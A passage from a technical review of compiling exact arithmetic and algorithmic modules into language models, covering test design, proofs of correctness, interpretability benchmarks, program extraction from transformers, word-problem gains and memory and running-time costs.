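Here $\alpha(h)$ is the probability both people assign to the weights in advance, and $p(Y \mid X; h)$ is the probability the network assigns to the correct answers $Y$ for the inputs $X$. In the version that Shaw and colleagues trained, weights take few bits to encode if they cluster around a few values, as compiled weights tend to.

They compared ordinary training, training on description length from random weights, and the same objective starting from weights that they had compiled with ALTA.

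| Starting weights | Objective | Bits for the weights | Accuracy on training data | Accuracy on longer strings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random | Ordinary training | Not applicable | 100% | 56.4% |
| Random | Description length | 2,800,000 | 100% | 60.4% |
| Compiled | Description length | 870 | 100% | 100% |

All three networks fit the training data perfectly, so training accuracy doesn't distinguish them. On longer strings, the two that started from random weights did little better than the 50% expected from guessing.

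The compiled weights need about 3,200 times fewer bits, so the objective strongly favours the general solution, but standard training didn't find it. Shaw and colleagues had the same problem with a two-layer network that only had to copy its input. They suspect that the penalty function for the weights collapses to a single cluster during training, when the solution that takes fewer bits needs several.

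The network in the last row had the rule from the start, so its perfect score isn't evidence about learning. Training from random weights doesn't always fail. Mohsenvand cites small recurrent networks, trained with a description-length objective, that provably add numbers of any length. For parity in a transformer, though, the obstacle seems to be searching for the weights, which compiling avoids.

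### Is the algorithm right, does it get the right input, and does it act at the right time?

A module inside a language model can fail in several places. Its algorithm may be wrong, it may misread the host's representation of the problem, or its gate may open or stay shut at the wrong moment. One accuracy figure mixes all of these together. The usual tests are more informative if one keeps track of what each can reveal:

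| Test | What a bad result would suggest |
| --- | --- |
| Longer inputs | The module looks for digits in the wrong places, or its algorithm or precision has a limit |
| Sums with long carries | The algorithm follows a carry only so far |
| New wording | The module misreads the problem, or its gate doesn't open |
| Near-miss prompts | The gate opens when it shouldn't |
| Switching the module off | If accuracy stays high, the host could already do the task |
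| Trained baseline with equal data | If the baseline does as well, the examples were enough without the rule |

An error total can combine failures with different causes. Sah reports that an earlier version of the circuits made 14 errors on 2,400 problems. Five were the carry errors from 16-bit rounding, in eight the host added digits to a correct answer, and in one, "99939-3=", the circuit never switched on.

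That last failure was a reading error. The token 999 came first in the text, where Granite's internal vectors are unusually large. Normalisation then shrank the signal for the token's length so much that the circuit no longer recognised a valid number. In a separate test of 32 sums placed at the start of the text, such as "999+1=", Granite solved only 23, and 32-bit arithmetic didn't help. Qwen solved all 32. The sums were easy, so a test of arithmetic alone would have missed the weakness.

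New wording can also separate reading from calculation. In the combined Gemma model, the navigate module's accuracy on rewritten problems was 90.8% with three instructions but only 70.5% to 73.0% with six to nine. If a module misreads some sentences, every extra sentence is another chance to go wrong, so this pattern fits the earlier evidence that sentences about turning were the problem. (With ten instructions it scored 100%, perhaps because those problems contained no turns.)

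A module that never acts would pass a near-miss test. One of Sah's test sets accidentally included cases where the circuit should act. Its 500 multiplications were all meant to be too large for the circuit, but 100 were within its limit of seven digits in total. In both hosts, the circuit acted on all 100 and on none of the other 400. Rivadeneira Quintero warns that prompts close to a task's usual form can open the gates of the agent-written modules too.

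Switching a module off shows whether it caused an improvement. Without its modules, but with the same software and 32-bit precision, the combined Qwen model's BIG-Bench Hard score drops from 41.05 to 19.75, and Gemma's drops from 32.86 to 10.28. The test works only if switching the module off undoes every change made to the host model. One web-of-lies module had also altered an original weight matrix, so setting its added outputs to zero didn't restore the host. Even when the test works, it doesn't show whether the module implements a general rule, because a module with a table of memorised answers would also pass.

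### A carry that random sums almost never contain

All ten of Rivadeneira Quintero's addition circuits, according to their reports, use an algorithm that can fail when enough neighbouring columns each have digits that sum to 9. The minimum is 5 to 8 columns, depending on the session.

Two random digits sum to 9 with probability 1/10. Count each run from its rightmost column. A run of at least $k$ columns begins in the ones column with probability $10^{-k}$. It can also begin in any of the next $n-k$ columns, but only if the column to its right doesn't sum to 9, which has probability 0.9. In a sum with $n$ columns, where $n$ is at least $k$, the expected number of such runs is therefore

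$$10^{-k}\,\bigl(1 + 0.9\,(n-k)\bigr)$$

The final test had 100 problems at every length from 1 to 30 digits. Over all 3,000 problems, the formula gives an expected 0.32 runs for $k=5$ and 0.00025 for $k=8$. A run can expose a fault only if a carry enters it from the right, which happens in slightly fewer than half of runs. If a circuit failed at five columns, there was about an 86% chance that the test contained no problem that could expose the fault. If it failed at eight, the test almost certainly contained none. The perfect scores are good evidence that the circuits find the right digits at every length, but very little evidence that they handle long carries.

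A single chosen sum tests this much better:

$$44444444 + 55555556 = 100000000$$

The ones column totals 10, and each of the other seven columns totals 9, so the carry must pass through seven columns. A circuit that could pass a carry through only four such columns would produce 99000000. Adding another 4 to the front of the first number and another 5 to the front of the second makes the carry pass through eight columns.

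These numbers have eight digits, and the agent could run the model on numbers of up to 12 digits. A circuit can therefore fail on a sum that the agent could have tested, even if it is reliable on random 30-digit sums that the agent never tried. Two numbers whose sum is a large power of ten usually have this form, as in 63718254 + 36281746, so a user who checks that two amounts add up to a round total could run into the problem.

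Sah's circuit accepts at most six digits, so a carry can travel only a short way, and problems like 999999 + 1 test the worst case. Neural Comprehension handles long carries by repeating its carry network. To handle them, Rivadeneira Quintero's circuits would need a wider window or a way to repeat the carry step, and a wider window would still limit how far a carry could travel.

### What data each method used

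A comparison with a trained baseline is hard to interpret unless the reader knows what data went into both systems. The table includes examples that helped someone choose or debug a design, even if they didn't directly determine any weights.

| Method | Where the weights came from | Task examples involved | Trained baseline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neural Comprehension (Weng and colleagues) | Compiled programs | One or two per module to select programs written by GPT-3.5; 1,500 per task to train the host on coin flips and last letters | About 1.1 million examples per task |
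| Tracr-Injection (Vergara-Browne and Soto) | Training to match a compiled program | 960,000 per task | Ordinary fine-tuning on the same tasks |
| Arithmetic circuit (Sah) | Formulas and a few measurements on unlabelled text | Failed problems that guided later changes | 12,800 examples |
| Agent-written circuits (Rivadeneira Quintero) | Code written by the agent | Practice problems in up to 50 batches, plus accuracy scores on hidden problems | 25,600 examples |
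| Parity network (Shaw and colleagues) | ALTA, for the compiled start | None needed to compile the rule | The same task from random weights |
| Sketchpad (Mohsenvand) | Training | All 2,446 possible steps with their correct outputs | None; the untrained host served as a control |

Of the methods that changed a host model, Tracr-Injection used by far the most examples, but it still failed several tests that its compiled program could pass.

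Rivadeneira Quintero's comparison used the same number of examples for both methods, but the agent also had the rule and the scores on longer numbers. In the smaller Qwen2.5-0.5B, the LoRA scored 81.5% on sums of up to 12 digits, 18.0% on 13 to 20 digits and 0.0% on longer sums.

Two other baselines with the same budget did no better. Activation steering raised accuracy on sums of up to 12 digits from 63.5% to 64.7%. An evolutionary search called CMA-ES, which tries many variations and keeps the better ones, reached 0.2% accuracy on sums of 21 to 30 digits.

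A stronger baseline would have position labels suited to addition, or would learn the individual steps of the procedure. Sketchpad takes the second approach.

### Sketchpad checks every possible step

Most tests of arithmetic sample from an enormous number of possible problems. Mohsenvand designed Sketchpad so that the network receives only a small number of different inputs, and then checked all of them.

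An ordinary program lays out the problem on a grid. At each step, it gives Qwen3.5-0.8B a picture of three cells, called a *view*, and a token for the current operation. For addition, the three cells contain the carry and the two digits in a column. The model outputs the column's total, and the program writes it on the grid and moves on to the next column. The model receives no earlier steps and none of the other digits.

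The carry cell can be blank or 1, and each of the other two cells can be blank or contain one of ten digits. Addition therefore has 2 × 11 × 11 = 242 possible views, however long the numbers are. Multiplication adds 1,553 views, and the operations for subtraction and division add 651, for a total of 2,446.

The sum 44444444 + 55555556 is easy for the model. After the ones column, it gets the same input in each of the next seven columns: a carry of 1, a 4 and a 5. If it correctly outputs 10 for that input, it can carry through any number of these columns.

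Division takes more care, because people usually estimate the next digit of a quotient by looking at the whole divisor. Sketchpad first scales both numbers so that the divisor's first digit is at least 5. It then estimates from only three digits, and the estimate is at most 2 too high. In 4,100 ÷ 59, for example, the model estimates the first digit from 41 ÷ 5, which gives 8. Multiplying and subtracting shows that 8 and 7 are both too large, so the model lowers the digit to 6. This needs only 400 views for the estimates and nine for lowering them.

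### What the proof covers

Let $c_t$ be the contents of the worksheet and the position of the view after $t$ steps. Let $f(v)$ be the model's output for view $v$. The program updates the worksheet with

$$c_{t+1} = \text{paint}\bigl(c_t,\, f(\text{view}(c_t))\bigr)$$

where "paint" means writing the output and moving on. Suppose the model gives the correct output for every view in the list. If the worksheet is correct after some step, the next view is in the list, the model's output is correct, and so is the next worksheet. By induction, the whole calculation is correct at any length. Mohsenvand proved this in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Under a mild condition, the converse holds too: a wrong output for any view that can occur would make some calculation go wrong.

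He then ran all 2,446 views, and the model got every one right. A sample could easily have missed some views. For example, nine sums with up to 1,024 digits used only 202 of the 242 addition views.

Rounding differences between devices could still change an answer. Mohsenvand therefore measured each view's *margin*, the amount by which the correct token's score exceeds the next highest. The smallest was 3.02, on a laptop running the model in a web browser with 16-bit numbers, so the answer there can't change if every score moves by less than 1.51. Processing several views together moved scores by at most 1.09 in his tests, although he couldn't try every combination. In an earlier version of the model, compressing the weights to 4 bits changed some margins from +9.4 to −8.9, which means a wrong token scored highest.

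The restriction to single views is essential. Mohsenvand also proved that if a model can read its earlier steps, as in chain of thought, no finite set of tests can guarantee correct answers at all lengths. The proof constructs a model that is right until its text gets too long. Suppose the longest test has $M$ tokens and the correct answer normally leads by $R$. An extra attention head gives the wrong answer a boost of

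$$\frac{4Rk}{3M + 5 + n}$$

where $n$ is the number of tokens so far and $k$ is how many of them are of a certain type. While $n$ is at most $M$, the boost is smaller than $R$, because $k$ can't exceed $n$. But if half of the tokens are of that type, the boost approaches $2R$ as the text grows, and the wrong answer wins. There is no evidence that real models contain a head like this. The construction shows only that passing every test up to some length can't rule one out.

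Rivadeneira Quintero's and Sah's circuits read digits from all over the prompt, so they can't use Sketchpad's shortcut. Any guarantee for them has to come from analysing the weights, as in Sah's proof that the carries are exact in 32-bit arithmetic.

### A memorised table and a program outside the network

Sketchpad's model learned its arithmetic through training rather than getting it from a compiler. Mohsenvand trained a LoRA on the full table, checked all rows every 100 steps, repeated those with small margins and stopped when every margin was at least 3. The original model passed 12 of the 2,446 views. With eight solved examples in the prompt, it passed 158 of the 2,380 views that weren't among the examples.

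In a plain sense, the network memorised a table, but the combined system is still general because a correct procedure uses that table repeatedly. Rules and memorised patterns are therefore less distinct than they first seem. The system's generality depends on whether the table covers every case the procedure can look up.

That procedure is in the external program, outside the network. The program also runs the outer loop of a division. The Lean proof assumes that this program presents only views from the table and that the pencil-and-paper methods are correct. Neither assumption has a computer-checked proof, but Mohsenvand argues for both in the paper. The program also checks every view as it runs, and he tested each procedure on 1,000 random problems. The host hasn't gained the ability to add long numbers in one pass.

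The model also still relies on statistics to read a problem and decide when to calculate. Mohsenvand trained a second adapter for conversation, which decides when to use the worksheet and writes the calculation. On 780 new test items, 99.4% of its calls were appropriate, and it made 98.9% of the calls it should have made. It wrote the correct calculation for 92.8% of word problems. For the other 7.2%, the worksheet could carry out the calculation perfectly without answering the question asked.

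The adapter also affected other abilities. On 1,069 fresh school-level word problems, the conversational version scored 5.8 percentage points below the original model, and it also did worse on the problems where it didn't use the worksheet. A switch that multiplies the adapter's output by zero restores the original model exactly, but it also turns off the arithmetic.

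## Interpretability studies: what a compiled module makes readable

When a module has no short list of possible inputs like Sketchpad's, a guarantee has to be based on its weights. Knowing what those weights do is therefore useful, and it is one of the main attractions of compiling. But "readable" can mean that people know what the module computes, that they understand why the host uses it on a particular input, or that the whole model has become easier to explain.

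Compiling a module explains only that module. If Tracr turns a parity program into weights, the program describes what those weights compute, apart from rounding errors. How well anyone understands what triggers the module depends on the design. Sah wrote the conditions for acting into the weights, so a reader can inspect them along with the arithmetic. In Qwenputer, Qwen's trained layers determine when to request a calculation, and compiling the processor doesn't explain how. Rivadeneira Quintero's agent wrote its own gates, but the gates respond to signals from the host, and a few opened when they shouldn't have. The host's original weights remain as hard to explain as before.

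### Tracr as a test for interpretability tools

Researchers usually apply interpretability tools to networks whose workings nobody knows, so it's hard to tell whether an explanation is right. Lindner and colleagues built Tracr to produce networks whose workings are known. One such tool is a *probe*, a small classifier trained to predict some feature, such as a carry, from the vectors at one layer. If it succeeds, the layer may contain the carry, or the probe may have computed it from the digits. In a compiled adder, a researcher can tell which by looking up where the carry is stored.

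Other tools, such as ACDC, search for a *circuit*, a small set of components and connections that can produce a behaviour by itself. ACDC's developers tested it on compiled models soon after Tracr appeared, and *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) still lists Tracr among the standard benchmarks.

Compiled models also let researchers study *superposition*, in which a network stores more features than its vectors have dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. Tracr normally avoids this by reserving separate entries for every variable, so Lindner and colleagues took away some of the room. They kept all the compiled weights fixed and trained a single matrix $W$ that squeezes the residual stream into fewer dimensions. Training minimised

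$$\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\text{loss}\big(f(x), \hat f_W(x)\big) + \sum_i \big(h_i(x) - \hat h_{W,i}(x)\big)^2\Big]$$

where $f$ and $\hat f_W$ are the outputs of the original and compressed models, and $h_i$ and $\hat h_{W,i}$ are the outputs of their layers. The second term rewards the compressed model for working the same way as the original as well as giving the same answers.

The program that computes the fraction of x's so far has 14 dimensions when compiled, and it worked about as well when compressed to 6. With 8 dimensions, the variables the program needs mostly kept dimensions of their own. The compression discarded the inputs for other letters, which don't affect the answer, and let the position variables overlap. The variable for "this token is x" also shared space with the input entry for x, which carries the same information.

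The result for sorting was less clear-cut. The compiled program works out each number's target position and then moves the number there. After compression, its accuracy was nearly perfect, but the average cosine similarity between its layer outputs and the original's was only about 0.8. Lindner and colleagues traced the difference to how the models represent the target position. The compiled model uses one entry per possible position, whereas the compressed model apparently stores the position as a single number. So training just one matrix moved the network away from its source code, even though the training objective included a term that favored staying close.

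### Known circuits in more realistic networks

Compiled weights are much cleaner than trained ones. In *InterpBench* (2024), Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues point out that most of a Tracr model's weights are zero and that none of its features are in superposition. An interpretability tool could rely on these properties and then fail on a trained model. Lindner and colleagues accept this objection and recommend treating success on compiled models as a minimum requirement.

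Gupta and colleagues responded by training new networks to follow compiled programs. Suppose a program and a network both process input A. Partway through, one of the program's variables is set to the value it would have for input B, and the activity of the matching network component is replaced with its activity for B. If the network implements the program, their answers should still match. An earlier training method used only these swaps, and components that were supposed to play no part influenced the answer. Gupta and colleagues also swapped activity in those components and penalised any change in the output.

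Gupta and colleagues' benchmark has 86 small transformers, 85 of them based on Tracr programs. In the example they plot, the weights are distributed much like those of an ordinarily trained network. Earlier comparisons, partly on Tracr models, could not establish whether ACDC or Subnetwork Probing was the better tool, but on this benchmark ACDC identified the true connections significantly better. Some of that gap may be an artefact of the benchmark, because Subnetwork Probing uses gradients to learn what to keep, and Gupta and colleagues noticed that gradients in these networks were very small, possibly because they had trained them so thoroughly. The networks are also tiny and perform only one task each.

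*Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* (2026) describes planting a behaviour in a fine-tuned model. Training on labelled examples of the behaviour updates only a reserved part of each adapter. Any circuit for the behaviour should therefore be in the reserved parts, but the method doesn't determine which pieces of them the circuit uses.

Known circuits can also expose problems with the scores that tools use to choose between circuits. The usual score, *faithfulness*, measures how little the model's output changes when researchers replace all activity outside the circuit. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared circuits of equal size in ten InterpBench models. In one model, when zeros replaced the outside activity, the worse circuit scored higher in 71.7% of comparisons between the known circuit and an altered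 version. On average, these worse circuits matched the full model's answers 61 percentage points less often than the better ones. When activity from other prompts was used instead of zeros, the error rate for the same model was 1.1%.

The developer of a compiled module doesn't have to search for its circuit. But anyone checking whether the host model also computes the answer elsewhere would need tools like these and could run into the same errors.

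### Reading a program's variables from GPT-2

Tracr-Injection makes a program's variables readable inside a pretrained model. Vergara-Browne and Soto decode a vector from GPT-2 by applying the linear map they fitted during training. The decoded vector has a block of entries for each variable, one per possible value, and they read off the value with the largest entry.

For the valid Shuffle-Dyck string "[(])", these are some of the decoded values after each bracket:

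| Token | Open square brackets | Open round brackets | Balanced so far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| [ | 1 | 0 | No |
| ( | 1 | 1 | No |
| ] | 0 | 1 | No |
| ) | 0 | 0 | Yes |

All of these are correct. At the colon after "Answer", where GPT-2 has to respond, the decoded result is also correct. But the decoded position there is 16, although the previous token's position is 13, so at least one variable seems slightly wrong. (It doesn't affect the answer in this case.)

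GPT-2 may not use a variable that can be decoded from it, so Vergara-Browne and Soto tested this by adding noise to the vector at the last layer matched to the program. They added it either in the directions that encode the answer according to the linear map or in the same number of random directions. They report results only for Shuffle-Dyck, where noise in the decoded directions did considerably more damage.

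This is reasonable evidence that GPT-2's answer depends on those directions, but the result was likely from the start, because the swaps during training had taught GPT-2 to ignore everything else. The test also can't show that each variable does what its label suggests. A sharper test would change one variable, for example the number of open round brackets from 0 to 1, and check whether the answer changes from "yes" to "no". Mohsenvand ran this kind of test by shifting a vector from one digit to another.

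The out-of-distribution failures are a bigger problem for the idea that GPT-2 runs a readable program. GPT-2 mostly failed the counting test with z's in place of y's, so either the variable labelled as the count no longer held the count, or GPT-2 no longer used it properly. Vergara-Browne and Soto think the model probably doesn't represent the same variables on inputs very unlike its training data.

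GPT-2 did very well on strings with a new type of bracket, which complicates this idea because the program has no variable for that type. The model must keep track of those brackets somehow, perhaps by reusing the variables for another type, and the decoder has no label for that use. A decoded value is therefore trustworthy only on inputs similar to the ones where someone has checked it.

### Training networks that convert to code

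In *Learning Transformer Programs*, Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023) worked in the opposite direction, training networks that convert into Python. They restricted the network so that every part has an equivalent in code. The residual stream holds separate named variables, each attention head reads a fixed choice of variables and follows an explicit matching rule, and each MLP is a lookup table. Gradient training can't directly make all-or-nothing choices, such as which variables a head reads, so it starts with mixtures of the options and gradually sharpens them until one remains.

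On short inputs, these *Transformer Programs* were over 99% accurate on five of seven tasks. But the code can be strange. One sorting program has about 300 lines, not counting the weights of its final scoring step. One of its heads checks whether the list contains a 1 when filling the first positions, and a 4 when filling most later ones. The result raises or lowers the scores of possible answers. Combining many such hints is enough to sort short lists of small numbers, but accuracy fell on longer inputs. Friedman and colleagues ask whether larger programs of this kind are really easier to understand.

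*What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, an audit by Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026), reports mixed results. One program, which labels each value in a list with the number of times it occurs, passed every sampled test but answered 6 for a list of seven 4s. Lee and colleagues read the code and found that the program counted to seven correctly but had no 7 among its possible answers, because no training example had needed one. They added examples with larger counts and retrained five models, which then got all 335,922 possible inputs right.

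Another program lists the values in a sequence from most to least frequent. It has over 2,000 lines of code and 96 attention and MLP components. Given the input 1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4, it returned 4, 4, 1 instead of 4, 3, 1. Lee and colleagues traced the mistake to a correct count of the 4s, which lowered the score for answer 3 by 8.6 but the score for answer 4 by only 1.4. They could explain individual errors like this one, but they did not recover the overall algorithm, even with all the code.

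Sharpening the choices can also change what the network computes. At one point during training, an addition model got 90.5% of sums right, while the program extracted from it got 14.2%.

*Weights to Code* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) aims for shorter programs. Each small MLP in its network normally takes just two numbers as input, and an automatic search finds a formula that fits the MLP's behaviour, such as $2u_1 + u_2$. The method again requires a specially designed network, so it can't explain an existing language model.

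### Extracting programs from ordinary transformers

*Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) studies small networks with the standard GPT-2 design. Huang and colleagues first rewrite a trained network as a program in a dialect of RASP, with a variable for every path that information can take through the attention heads. The program is exact if each normalisation step acts as a fixed linear operation, but its length grows exponentially with the number of layers. They then remove the parts that have little effect on the output and, where possible, replace the remaining matrices with simple operations such as "attend to the same token".

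One four-layer network had learned to find the most frequent character in a string. Its first program had 16,201,616 lines, and the pruned program had three. The pruned program averages over all tokens to get each character's share of the string, then outputs the character with the largest share. For a one-layer network on the same task, the program went from 56 lines to three.

Huang and colleagues trained the networks on inputs of up to about 50 tokens. They counted an extraction as successful if the program matched the network's output on at least 90% of test inputs, which had up to 150 tokens.

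| Type of task | Network handled longer inputs | Of these, gave a program | Network failed on longer inputs | Of these, gave a program |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Algorithmic | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

Extraction worked for 17 of the 22 tasks on which a network handled longer inputs, and for none of the six on which none did. This is good evidence that ordinary training can produce the kind of rule that a compiler starts from, at least in small networks trained on a single task.

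The contrast is probably less sharp than it looks in the table. A program for a network that fails on long inputs has to reproduce those failures. When Huang and colleagues required a match only at the training lengths, they also obtained programs for some of these networks. A 90% match also easily allows rare exceptions, such as long carries in addition.

Huang and colleagues think a whole language model is unlikely to reduce to a simple program, because its training data is so varied. They suggest that it might contain short programs for particular tasks, but leave testing this to future work.

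### Can anyone read thousands of written neurons?

There is only indirect evidence on whether people could understand a circuit like Rivadeneira Quintero's 6,252-neuron multiplier from its weights. Lee and colleagues couldn't fully explain 96 components, but those came from training, which didn't require them to form a tidy algorithm. An agent that writes thousands of neurons presumably generates most of them in loops, using the same formula for each column, so its circuit should be much more regular.

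Two AI models translated the Breakout network back into Python, which is encouraging, but that network was not part of a larger model. A circuit inside Qwen takes its inputs from directions that Qwen learned during training. The circuit's source code can show which direction a neuron reads, but only experiments on Qwen can establish what that direction represents.

For now, reading the code and the agents' reports is probably the practical way to understand these circuits. For example, the agents disclosed in their reports that the addition circuits are weak on long carries. Someone with only the finished weights could easily have missed this, so it matters whether developers also publish the code.

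Automatic checking can't yet replace the code, because the time it takes grows very quickly with input length. For one of Lee and colleagues' small programs, a solver took about 100 minutes to check inputs of length seven and hadn't finished length eight after eight hours. Knowing how each module works may not be enough to predict how several will behave together. Rivadeneira Quintero had the code for every Gemma module but still needed test runs to find the conflict between multiplication and tracking.

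## Usefulness and cost: word problems, external tools and running time

People usually describe a situation to a language model rather than give it a bare 20-digit sum, and the model has to work out which calculation is needed before doing it. An exact module helps only with doing the calculation, so its value in ordinary use depends on how often the model makes mistakes in that step.

### Word problems with large numbers

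Weng and colleagues tested their addition and subtraction modules on two sets of word problems. The first, AddSub+, consists of simple school problems with the numbers changed to have up to 20 digits. Three large host models did badly on the longer numbers without the modules, and adding the modules helped a lot. This is close to the best case for a module, because the difficulty is in the arithmetic rather than in turning the story into an equation.

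GSM8K-Hard (also written GSM-HARD) is a version of GSM8K with larger numbers, and its problems usually take several steps. Weng and colleagues selected the problems that need only addition, only subtraction or both. They compared chain of thought, PAL (where the host writes a Python program) and chain of thought with modules. The table shows the average accuracy of Llama-2-7B, Llama-2-70B and GLM-130B.

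| Problems | Chain of thought | PAL | Modules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Addition only | 18.8% | 20.8% | 21.2% |
| Subtraction only | 12.0% | 14.1% | 15.6% |
| Both | 9.3% | 14.8% | 22.2% |

The modules did best in every row, but the problem sets seem to have been very small. All but one of the scores behind the addition row are multiples of 1/16, so that set probably had 16 problems. By the same reasoning, the other sets probably had 111 and 18. If so, the three hosts together solved 74 of 435 problems with modules, 65 with PAL and 54 with neither.

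The exception is GLM-130B's 7.2% on addition with modules, which isn't a possible score on 16 problems. If the true figure was one problem in 16, or 6.3%, the modules and PAL tied on addition at 10 of 48. The better method also varied by host. Llama-2-7B got 18.7% of the addition problems right with PAL and 12.5% with modules, while Llama-2-70B got 37.5% with PAL and 43.8% with each of the other methods.

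I therefore read the table as weak evidence that modules are about as good as generated code for these older hosts, which failed more than three quarters of the problems with either method.

### Ordinary school problems

The benefit nearly disappears when the numbers are of ordinary size. On GSM8K, the modules raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 60.20% to 60.42%, or three more problems out of 1,319. They helped three T5 models fine-tuned on GSM8K's training problems solve one, one and two more problems. The largest gain on any standard set was for GPT-3 on the original AddSub problems, from 57.22% to 60.25%.

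Weng and colleagues suggest that modules for more operations would help more. Sah's results with circuits that also multiply give a rough idea of how much more. Accuracy on all of GSM8K rose from 73.16% to 74.15% for Granite and from 75.59% to 76.35% for Qwen.

With the circuit, Granite solved 52 problems that the original model had missed and missed 39 that the original had solved, a net gain of 13. Qwen gained 19 and lost 9, a net gain of 10. Sah designed this test to check that accuracy didn't fall by more than two percentage points, and both models passed easily. The evidence for improvement is weaker. The one-sided 95% lower bound on the change was −0.21 points for Granite, which is compatible with no gain, and +0.10 for Qwen, which barely excludes it.

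The circuit's arithmetic may not account for every changed answer. In one problem Sah traced, the circuit in an earlier Granite version never acted, but tiny rounding differences still changed the host model's answer. Adding the circuit changed Qwen's accuracy by between −1 and +3 points on 100 GSM8K problems under five decoding settings.

### Exact results that the host misread

That earlier Granite version also shows how a correct calculation can make a model worse. Its circuit wrote each digit of an answer as a separate token, whereas Granite normally writes up to three digits in one token. Correct answers on the first 60 GSM8K problems fell from 41 to 22. The model solved no new problems, and in 18 of the 19 it no longer solved, the circuit had calculated correctly.

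Sah thinks strings of single-digit tokens appeared in Granite's training data mostly in decimals and version numbers. After the circuit wrote 64 as the tokens 6 and 4, Granite gave its final answer as 6.4. In another problem, Granite copied only the 8 from 80, and the next line became 2 × 8 = 16. In four cases, Granite began to write that a correct result, such as 5 × 250 = 1250, might be wrong.

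To check the explanation, Sah gave the unmodified Granite the same text with the number split into single digits. In the two examples Sah describes, it made the same mistakes, but it continued correctly when the number had its usual tokens. So the inserted weights did not directly cause the mistakes. After Sah changed the circuit to write the usual tokens, Granite solved 42 of the 60 problems.

An arithmetic test would not have revealed this, because the digit-by-digit version scored slightly higher than the final version on bare sums (99.42% against 97.08%).

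### What a perfect calculator could fix

Rivadeneira Quintero measured the maximum gain from exact arithmetic on GSM-HARD. With chain of thought, Qwen2.5-1.5B solved 23.5% of 400 problems. A perfect external calculator for addition and subtraction raised that to 28.25%, a gain of 4.75 points, just short of the preregistered threshold of five. A perfect calculator for all four operations raised it to 32.0%.

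A rough model helps to interpret these numbers. Let $s$ be the probability that the host gets everything except the arithmetic right, and $c$ the probability that its arithmetic is then right too. Then

$$P(\text{correct}) \approx s \times c$$

A perfect calculator sets $c$ to 1, so $s$ is about 0.32 for this host. Without the calculator, $c$ is about 0.235/0.32, or 0.73. Even a flawless module for all four operations can't raise accuracy above 32%. The host failed 306 of 400 problems on its own and 272 with the calculator.

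Most of the remaining failures presumably come from mistakes in setting up the problem, such as choosing the wrong operation, missing a condition or leaving out a step. But the experiment doesn't separate the failures by cause, and some could have other causes, such as an answer in the wrong format.

A stronger host has a higher $s$, but it usually also makes fewer arithmetic mistakes on numbers of ordinary size. That would explain why GPT-3.5 gained only three problems. Modules might help capable hosts considerably with very large numbers, but those hosts can generally call a calculator too.

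The actual modules would fall short of this ceiling because they act only on certain formats. Rivadeneira Quintero's addition modules respond to one fixed question and stay off when a sum comes up partway through a word problem. Sah's circuits are much more useful because they read equations that the host writes as it reasons. But they are designed to ignore dollar amounts, decimals, divisions and chains of operations, which are all common in school problems. In the problem where the circuit never acted, every equation contained a dollar sign. Loosening these restrictions would risk more false triggers.

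### An external calculator as the alternative

An ordinary calculator is exact, accepts longer numbers and doesn't change the host model's weights. As a baseline, Sah used an outside program that detects the calculation and passes it to Python. This setup solved all 1,200 test problems, slightly more than the circuits did in either host. Sah agrees that an external calculator is the straightforward choice when the software running the model can pause it and call a program. The argument for internal modules therefore depends on their other advantages.

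One possible benefit is that a model can calculate without an outside service, which Sah has largely demonstrated. A version of the modified models loads in the standard Hugging Face software, needs no other program for the arithmetic and can continue its sentence after the answer. This could matter on a system that allows model weights but forbids running code written by a model. The security argument applies mainly to replacing a general Python interpreter, since a calculator that only does arithmetic is much safer. Sah also argues that a server producing many replies at once wouldn't have to interrupt them for tool calls. That's plausible, but Sah's timings compare the circuits only with the unmodified hosts.

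Other systems are less self-contained. LM² still needs an outside program for routing and decoding. Chawla and Dhiman point out that a separate story model could also run locally, but didn't compare the resources the two arrangements use. Rivadeneira Quintero's modules come with their own model code, which the user has to trust and run. A system that forbids unfamiliar code might have to reject them too.

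The second claimed advantage is differentiability. Neural Comprehension doesn't demonstrate it, but Saldyt and Kambhampati's small lookup-table calculator does. For circuits behind gates, keeping a circuit fully inactive conflicts with learning when to use it. Rivadeneira Quintero's gates are products of ReLU and step functions, so when one is firmly shut, a small change in its input has no effect, and gradient training would get no signal about when to open it.

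Weng and colleagues argue that modules work for models that can't write code. That is true of T5 on coin flips, but a calculator with the same trigger would work too. The advantage also matters less than it did in 2023, because even fairly small open models can now format a tool call.

### Running time and memory

Weng and colleagues found that adding neural modules increased running time on a GPU by 1% to 3%. For example, T5-small took 5.280 seconds on the coin-flip task without the parity module and 5.431 seconds with it. Larger T5 models had about the same delay in seconds, which was a smaller percentage of their running time.

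These timings cover only the coin-flip and last-letter tasks, whose modules have 2.2 million and 62,600 parameters. The addition module is far bigger and repeats its carry step up to 40 times, so it should add more than 3% to the running time of a host as small as T5-small. Weng and colleagues also claim that their system is more efficient than calling a tool, but the timings compare it only with plain T5.

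How much memory and time Sah's circuits need depends heavily on how the software stores them. The table gives GPU memory and the time to read a 2,048-token prompt on an Nvidia A100.

| Version | Granite: memory | Granite: time | Qwen: memory | Qwen: time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unmodified host | 6.83 GiB | 95.6 ms | 7.94 GiB | 290.8 ms |
| Circuit, dense storage | 13.55 GiB | 347.5 ms | 19.09 GiB | 847.9 ms |
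| Circuit, sparse storage, 16-bit | 7.89 GiB | 130.1 ms | 10.65 GiB | 433.7 ms |
| Circuit, sparse storage, 32-bit | 8.93 GiB | 215.2 ms | 13.17 GiB | 524.7 ms |

Dense storage puts the host's weights and the circuit's into the same enlarged matrices. More than 99.9% of the added entries are zeros, but the GPU stores them and multiplies by them anyway. Sparse storage keeps the two sets of weights apart and skips most of the zeros. This works because the host and the circuit share little besides the normalisation factor. If $h$ is the host's part of the vector, with $d$ entries, and $g$ is the circuit's, with $K$, the factor is

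$$\lambda = \left(\frac{\lVert h\rVert^2 + \lVert g\rVert^2}{d+K} + \varepsilon\right)^{-1/2}$$

The software adds up the squares in each part, combines the two totals and then scales the parts separately.

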